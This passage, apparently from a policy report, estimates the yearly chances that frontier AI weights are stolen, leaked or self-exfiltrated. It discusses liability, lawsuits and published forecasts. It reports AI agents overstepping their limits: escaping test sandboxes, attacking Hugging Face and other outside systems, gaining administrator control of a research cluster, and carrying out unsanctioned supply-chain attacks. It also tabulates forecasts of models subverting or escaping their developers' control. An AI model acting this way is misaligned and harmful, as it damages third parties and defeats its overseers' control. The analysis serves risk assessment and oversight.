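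They also fit a pattern in which a company's work grows faster than its checks, and the company later pauses to catch up. In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using. Afterwards, some of its reviewers still dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

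A company can learn from failures it survives. An agent that exploits a badly designed training task does little harm, and engineers can fix the task the next day. But if a developer discovers a weakness in its security because somebody has copied a model's weights, fixing the weakness can only protect the next model.

The pauses were also easier because OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the same summer, so neither could race far ahead of the other. Stopping alone is harder. Anthropic seems to agree, because it distinguishes a company's own decisions to slow down from an industry-wide arrangement, and it wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. It would have less reason to ask for one if it thought its own caution was enough.

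### Changed promises and fired researchers

Developers have also weakened some of their published commitments. In May 2025, about a week before it activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy so that these protections no longer had to stop theft by employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the model weights. These employees were among the people best placed to steal a model. Anthropic may have recognised that it couldn't meet the broader standard, but a commitment does little to constrain a company that can narrow it just before it takes effect.

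Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to bind itself alone while competitors pushed ahead. This is the reasoning described in the race models, and it came from a company that had presented itself as unusually careful. Anthropic later paused some of its work that year, so weaker promises don't always lead to less caution, but they do mean that outsiders have to trust the company's judgement each time.

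A watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denies (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026).

OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. According to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

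Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. A company that guards valuable secrets needs to enforce its rules, including against people with good motives. But the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, the firings could make the next failure harder to catch, even if OpenAI was justified. The company's staff had seen warning signs weeks before the July attack, and a developer can correct mistakes only if employees are willing to press concerns their managers don't want to hear.

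### Whether liability would change the balance

A developer would have more reason to prevent harm to others if it had to pay for that harm. In the spending example, $40 billion of the $50 billion in harm fell on other people. If courts made the developer pay a quarter of that $40 billion, it would plan for a loss of $20 billion, spend about $347 million a year and accept a 2.2 percent chance of theft. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it would choose the $607 million budget that is best for society.

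Criminal law may do little in cases like the Hugging Face attack. The security expert Marcus Hutchins pointed out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking a website is a crime only if done knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. State governments have therefore turned to investigations and civil lawsuits. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and Alabama opened its own investigation in August.

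California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. The state also lists other targets of OpenAI's agents, including foreign government databases of sensitive health information.

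OpenAI's best defence may be that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. But a company that suspects its model can find unknown flaws should expect it to find some in the sandbox, even if nobody can predict which ones. The court is more likely to ask whether OpenAI took enough precautions in case the sandbox failed. The company's spokesperson told Boone that it takes misalignment seriously and has cooperated constructively with the attorney general's office. The state disputes that it cooperated, saying OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

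The lawsuit relies on two laws. One forbids unfair and deceptive business practices and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 or so occasions on which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents as one violation, the maximum penalty would be about $200,000, which is negligible for a company of this size. If it counted every Californian whom OpenAI had misled about its safety, the maximum could be billions of dollars.

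The other law covers public nuisances, which are activities that endanger or interfere with the public. It would let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models. California also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices the state is challenging. These remedies could matter more than the penalties, because a judge can require a specific precaution whatever it costs, and taking away the profits removes part of the reward for moving fast.

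The court had not ruled by early December, so the case has not yet changed developers' legal duties to the public. It may still affect their behaviour, because lawyers can now tell any developer's board that a state has sued over a containment failure.

Liability does less to make developers guard against theft. Nobody can sue over a theft that stays hidden, and even if the theft is known, a victim would have to show that a particular attack depended on the stolen model. The thief would also share the blame. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so it has no more financial reason to prevent a disaster ten times worse than one that would bankrupt it.

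The effect of lawsuits on the race between AI developers depends on which developers can be sued. If every US developer faces similar lawsuits, a careful company doesn't fall behind its American rivals by spending more on security. But US courts have much less power over developers in China, and US companies can use that as an argument against stricter rules.

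## Estimating the probability

No developer has published a measured chance of losing its model weights. Any estimate has to come from known incidents, judgements about developers' defences, similar failures in other fields, or forecasters' opinions. These estimates range from a fraction of a percent to near certainty, mostly because they are answers to different questions.

### What a record without thefts can rule out

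By early December 2026, no theft of a frontier model's weights by outsiders was publicly known. Suppose that every developer has the same yearly chance *p* of such a theft and that the developers' fates are independent. The chance of seeing no theft in *n* developer-years is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the value of *p* that would give a clean record only a 5 percent chance. For small *p*, this is about

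*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

Assume five frontier developers over four years, which makes 20 developer-years. The upper bound is 3 ÷ 20, or 15 percent per developer per year. (The exact answer is 14 percent.) At 15 percent each, the chance of at least one theft among the five in a given year is

1 − 0.85^5 = 56 percent

Four years without a known theft are therefore compatible with a better than even chance each year of a theft from at least one developer. Including more developers doesn't lower that figure much. With ten developers over the same four years, the upper bound on the annual probability of theft is 7.5 percent for each developer, but 54 percent for the group. Lowering the bound to 1 percent per developer would take 300 developer-years without a known theft, or 60 years for five developers.

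Laplace's rule of succession is a traditional way to get a best estimate rather than an upper bound. It treats every value of *p* from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before looking at the record. After 20 developer-years with no recorded theft, it gives 1 ÷ 22, or 4.5 percent a year. But few people in 2023 would have thought a 90 percent yearly chance of theft as plausible as a 1 percent chance. Someone who strongly believed at the start that such thefts are rare would end up well below 4.5 percent, and 20 developer-years are too few to show which starting belief is right.

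Undetected thefts weaken the bound further. If only a fraction *d* of thefts become public, the clean record limits *p* × *d* rather than *p*, and the bound becomes

*p* = 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*)

If *d*, the share of thefts that become public, is 40 percent, the bound for each of the five developers rises from 15 to 37.5 percent a year, and the corresponding chance of at least one theft among them rises to 90 percent. If *d* is only 20 percent, which may be more realistic for thefts by spies, the bound rises to 75 percent, which is too high to rule out almost any plausible rate of theft.

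The calculation also assumes the same risk of theft in 2023 and 2026, although the models of 2026 are far more useful to a thief and their developers spend more on guarding them. The estimate for leaks has the same problem. If Meta is counted among the five developers, the LLaMA leak is one leak in 20 developer-years, or 5 percent a year per developer, with an upper bound of about 22 percent. The leading developers now rarely send closed weights to outsiders, so the current rate is probably lower.

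### From security levels to yearly chances

Another approach is to estimate how many attacks to expect and how likely each is to succeed. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanies *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about rapid AI progress, adapts RAND's security levels for this purpose. In Dean's version, a developer reaches a level when it has a 95 percent chance of withstanding an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal its weights within two months.

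That leaves a 5 percent chance per attempt. If *a* attackers of that class try each year, independently, the yearly chance of a theft is

1 − 0.95^*a*

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23 percent for five attempts and 64 percent for 20. A developer could therefore meet the standard against criminal gangs and still lose its model to one. The figure for 20 attempts is probably too high, since gangs tend to use the same methods and a defender who catches one gang can prepare for the next. Attackers in a more capable class would have a better than 5 percent chance on each attempt.

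Nobody outside the developers and intelligence agencies knows how many serious attempts to steal models take place. Given the likely costs, states probably have reason to try even when they expect to fail. Dean, following RAND, puts the budget of a standard operation by a leading state-backed group at up to $10 million, and that of a top-priority one at up to $1 billion. If a frontier model were worth $1 billion to a government (an assumed figure), a $10 million operation would be worth attempting at any chance of success above 1 percent. This calculation leaves out the diplomatic damage from getting caught, which could be large for an ally and small for a country already under sanctions.

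### Counting containment failures

Containment failures are common enough to count. In Anthropic's first search, six of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500, had ended in attacks on real systems. If each run carried this chance independently, the chance of at least one attack in 10,000 similar runs would be

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^10,000 = 35 percent

The arithmetic is right, but the runs were not independent. Four of the six attacked the same company, and all six involved the same misconfiguration by one supplier, as did a seventh that Anthropic found later. This kind of calculation can give very different answers depending on what one counts as a separate failure and which runs one compares it with.

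| What counts as a failure | Compared with | Rate | Chance of at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first six runs | 141,006 hacking-test runs | 1 in 23,500 | 35% |
| The three incidents they belong to | 141,006 hacking-test runs | 1 in 47,000 | 19% |
| The one shared misconfiguration | 141,006 hacking-test runs | 1 in 141,000 | 7% |
| All seven runs | 481 million records of many kinds | 1 in 69 million | 0.015% |
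| Ten runs at AISI | 122 runs of one exercise | 1 in 12 | Nearly 100% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of more than five million because they describe different situations. Most of Anthropic's 481 million records come from training and tests in which nobody asked Claude to hack anything. AISI's agents were doing a hacking exercise with an open connection. Their rate helps estimate how often such an agent misbehaves, but not how often an agent escapes a closed sandbox.

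A fault shared by many runs changes the pattern of failures as well as the rate. Suppose that 1 percent of test set-ups have an open connection by mistake, and that 1 run in 235 in those set-ups ends in an attack. The average rate is still 1 attack in 23,500 runs. But a developer that does all its 10,000 runs in one set-up has only a 1 percent chance of any attack, compared with 35 percent if each run carried the average risk independently. If its set-up is faulty, it should expect about 43 attacks.

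In OpenAI's more extreme case, the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were following one agent's lead, so they count as one event when estimating how often such attacks will happen. The case is also a poor guide to commercial products, which run with safeguards that OpenAI had removed for the test.

Models change too quickly for old rates to stay valid. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) tracks hacking ability with an index that combines several tests, and Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the earlier trend. Extrapolating from 2025 models would have underestimated what agents could do in July 2026. Newer models also do not necessarily behave better. AISI reported in September 2026 that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than OpenAI's earlier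 models had.

For containment failures, an expected number is more informative than a probability. At least six separate incidents in 2026 involved Anthropic's or OpenAI's agents acting on outside systems: Anthropic's four, the German website and Hugging Face. If the two companies ran the same amount of testing in 2027 and their new precautions prevented half of such incidents, they should expect three. Assuming that incidents occur independently, the chance of at least one would be

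1 − *e*^(−3) = 95 percent

where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718. If the precautions prevented 90 percent, the expected number would be 0.6 and the chance of at least one 45 percent. Even a very successful clean-up would therefore leave a substantial chance of another incident within a year. Six is also a minimum, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found or disclosed.

### Adding up the routes

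A developer can lose exclusive possession of its weights by several routes, and each adds to the total. Assume, for one developer, a yearly chance of 3 percent for theft by outsiders, 2 percent for a leak by insiders and 1 percent for a model copying itself out. None of these is a measurement. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one loss is

1 − ∏(1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 5.9 percent

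where ∏ means multiplying together the chances of avoiding each kind of loss. Over five years it comes to 1 − 0.941^5, or 26 percent. Containment failures that leave the weights in place don't belong in this sum, because they are so likely that they would hide the rarer losses.

The three routes are unlikely to be fully independent, because careless control over who can read the weights helps a hacker with a stolen password, a dishonest engineer and an agent working through an engineer's account. For a single developer in a single year, this dependence makes little difference to the total probability. Whatever form it takes, the total must lie between 3 percent, if leaks and self-exfiltration happen only in years when a theft also happens, and 6 percent, if no two of the three ever happen in the same year.

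Shared causes matter much more when several developers are involved. If five developers each have an independent 5.9 percent chance per year of losing a model, the chance that at least one of them does is 26 percent. If the only danger were a flaw in software that all five use, the chance of any loss would be 5.9 percent, but all five would lose their models together. The real situation is somewhere in between. OpenAI's package server ran Artifactory, another company's product, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). An unknown flaw in such a product could expose several developers in the same week.

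Uncertainty about the quality of security has a similar effect. Suppose that the five developers are about equally secure, but outsiders think each one's yearly chance of a loss is equally likely to be 1 percent or 10.8 percent. The average is still 5.9 percent. Over five years, the chance of at least one loss among the five is 22 percent in the first case and 94 percent in the second, which averages 58 percent. Treating 5.9 percent as a known figure would give 78 percent. A forecaster might report 58 percent while knowing that the true figure is probably close to either 22 or 94 percent.

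The yearly chances may also rise or fall. If the chance of self-exfiltration doubled each year from 1 to 16 percent while the other two stayed the same, the five-year total for one developer would rise from 26 to 44 percent. If better security instead halved the combined chance each year, the total would be about 11 percent. More capable models could raise or lower the chances. Epoch AI thinks the most capable models had mainly helped defenders up to July 2026, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic restricted who could use them for hacking. It expects many more serious attacks if that level of ability becomes widely available or if AI systems again attack on their own initiative.

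### Laboratories, bomb projects and hacking tools

Other organisations have spent decades trying to keep dangerous things inside, and their failures provide a rough check on the assumed figures.

Biological laboratories have the best statistics. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated an infection rate from US records of work with dangerous microbes in high-security laboratories. There were four staff infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years, or at least 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. At that rate, a thousand laboratories would have an 86 percent chance of at least one infection in any given year. Most infected workers don't start an outbreak, but some do. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the virus infected researchers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing, and in Beijing it spread to other people and killed a researcher's mother.

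Experts have reached very different answers even in this field. Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose work Lipsitch and Inglesby had criticised, multiplied the effects of each precaution in his laboratory and concluded that an infection that spread to others would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Such a calculation assumes that the precautions fail independently, but a single careless habit can defeat several at once. A developer could make the same mistake by multiplying the failure rates of sandboxes, monitoring and staff judgement, all three of which failed at OpenAI within a few weeks.

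AI weights are less likely than viruses to be released by accident, but more likely to be stolen. A laboratory worker can carry a virus home without knowing it, and a trace is enough to start an epidemic, whereas a terabyte of weights seldom leaves a building by chance and cannot run without expensive chips. Few people try to steal viruses from laboratories, and a virus does not try to escape, as an AI system might. A copied file is also harder to notice than an outbreak, which makes people ill.

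Nuclear weapons projects are a better comparison for spying. Dean assumes that about 0.5 percent of key staff at the leading US AI company leak secrets to a rival state, which is roughly the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs. If each person independently has that chance of being a spy, a group of 200 contains at least one with a probability of

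1 − 0.995^200 = 63 percent

and a group of 20 with a probability of about 10 percent. In a January 2025 poll that Dean reports, about ten workshop participants gave an average of 51 percent for at least one foreign spy or coerced person among 200 top researchers on a US government AI project, even if the government tried to screen them out.

The 0.5 percent figure covers the whole project, not one year, and counts only the spies whom investigators or historians have identified. Klaus Fuchs, the most damaging of them, confessed in January 1950, several months after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. The nuclear figure is more useful for estimating the loss of research secrets than the loss of weights, because a physicist could memorise the main ideas of a bomb, but nobody can memorise a trillion weights.

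Leaked hacking tools are the closest analogy to stolen weights, because they are also secret, copyable files that become dangerous in other hands. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and criminals and states soon built them into worms that shut down hospitals and shipping companies. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing hacking tools that a CIA employee had taken about a year earlier. The CIA's inquiry concluded that the agency might never have noticed the theft if a foreign state had received the files and not published them. The inquiry could not establish how much the employee took, but estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, the upper figure being equivalent to 34 copies of a one-terabyte model.

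These cases don't provide a reliable yearly rate, because only the agencies know how many losses they have hidden. As a rough illustration, if the NSA and CIA each held such tools for 20 years and lost them once, that would be two losses in 40 agency-years, or 5 percent a year, with a 95 percent range from about 0.6 to 18 percent. Choosing these agencies because they lost their tools biases the estimate upwards, while any losses that stayed secret bias it downwards. Both agencies had more experience of guarding secrets than any AI company and didn't have to serve paying customers from the same network, so a yearly chance of a few percent for an AI developer does not look alarmist.

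### Published forecasts

Few people have published a probability that someone will steal a frontier model's weights or that a model will escape. The larger expert surveys mostly concern harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of experts, skilled forecasters and the public. The survey's topics included mass deaths, cybercrime losses, authoritarianism and government limits on model releases, but the paper lists no question about stolen weights.

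The clearest expert opinion on theft comes from a workshop on AI security in Berkeley in November 2024, which Dean reports. Of 27 participants who answered, 21 agreed that a state actor "will most likely steal" frontier weights from a US company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed. The 78 percent who agreed is a share of people, not a probability of theft. If "most likely" means at least 50 percent over the five years, and the danger is spread evenly over five developers, each has a yearly chance of at least

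1 − 0.5^(1/25) = 2.7 percent

A forecast that sounds dramatic for the whole industry means a fairly small yearly chance for each company. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried than the average security specialist, but they also know the subject better.

Prediction markets have produced higher figures on thinner evidence. Manifold is a site where people bet play money on questions. In about May 2026, 36 traders on its question *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights…* gave a 41 percent chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose before 2027 that a cyberattack had taken the weights of one of its proprietary models. With about seven months left, that implies a chance of roughly 60 percent a year for the four together, or 20 percent each. This is slightly above the 19 percent upper bound for four developers with four clean years each, although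 the market counts only thefts that a company discovers and announces. The price was probably too high, since none of the four had made such an announcement by early December.

The Manifold market *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights…* stood at 50 percent for attribution before 2030, but only about three people had traded, so the price is very weak evidence.

Forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus have a mixed record. In 2022 Meta shared OPT-175B, a large language model, with selected researchers. The 57 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available…* (2022) put the chance of a leak or hack by the start of 2023 at 1 percent, and neither happened. LLaMA, which Meta had shared in much the same way, leaked two months after the deadline. That leak doesn't prove the OPT-175B forecast wrong, but anyone who had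 applied the forecast to LLaMA would have been badly misled.

AI agents also broke into outside systems sooner than forecasters expected. On Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems outside its designated environment?* (2025), 14 forecasters gave a median date of July 2028 and a 25 percent chance of it happening before the end of January 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to an outsider's machine in January 2026.

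A later Metaculus question, *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"…*, concerns self-exfiltration directly. In September 2026, 14 forecasters gave a 7 percent chance that it would be confirmed by the end of the year that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had taken any OpenAI weights. Since an exfiltration could happen and stay unconfirmed, their estimate that it happened should be at least 7 percent, and may be much higher.

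Dean gives the most detailed numbers on escape, estimating the chance that an attempt would succeed at the scenario's fictional leading US company, which improves its security and automates its research very quickly. "Partial subversion" means a model controls enough of its developer's computers to run unmonitored work, and people either don't know or can't regain control without shutting the machines down. This is close to a rogue deployment. "Full subversion" means the model controls a whole cluster, including the software for switching it off.

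| Chance of success | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial subversion | 1% | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| Full subversion | Under 1% | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| Self-exfiltration | Under 1% | 1% | 4% | 30% |

The probability rises steeply because the scenario assumes that hacking ability improves enormously during 2027. In the January 2025 poll, participants thought that a model could escape from a data centre built to SL4 once it could do hacking tasks that would take five top professionals about 300 days. Dean expected that by December 2026 models would manage only tasks that would take such a team about five hours, then lowered the estimated chances of escape at later dates to allow for better security.

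Real models seem to be advancing at least as fast as forecast. Epoch AI reports that by July 2026 Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over simulated company networks, which would take human experts several working days. For comparison, five people working for five hours do about three working days of work in total. Also in July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over one of its research clusters. This may not count as partial subversion, because staff noticed and regained control, but it makes the 1 percent estimate for December 2026 look low.

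A forecast must combine a model's chance of success with the chance that it tries. If the scenario's December 2027 model had a 10 percent chance of trying to copy itself out and a 30 percent chance of succeeding if it tried, the overall chance would be 3 percent. Both the 10 percent figure and the arrival of such a model by that date are assumptions. Cotra's forecast that agents would probably be able to maintain a covert deployment within six months of the July attack also doesn't estimate how likely they are to try.

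Forecasts of harm are sometimes mistaken for forecasts of release. In about May 2026, 26 traders on Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident…* gave a 25 percent chance of an incident causing more than $100 million in damage during the year. Such an incident could involve a malfunctioning trading program that never left its owner's servers, but a spy quietly copying a model would not count. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give 5 percent as the probability at which governments should treat the worst case as a security priority, not as an estimate of how likely it is. Forecasts of an AI takeover differ even more from forecasts of release, because they depend on a system's goals and how much power it can gain. Most releases so far, such as the leak of LLaMA, did not make a takeover more likely.
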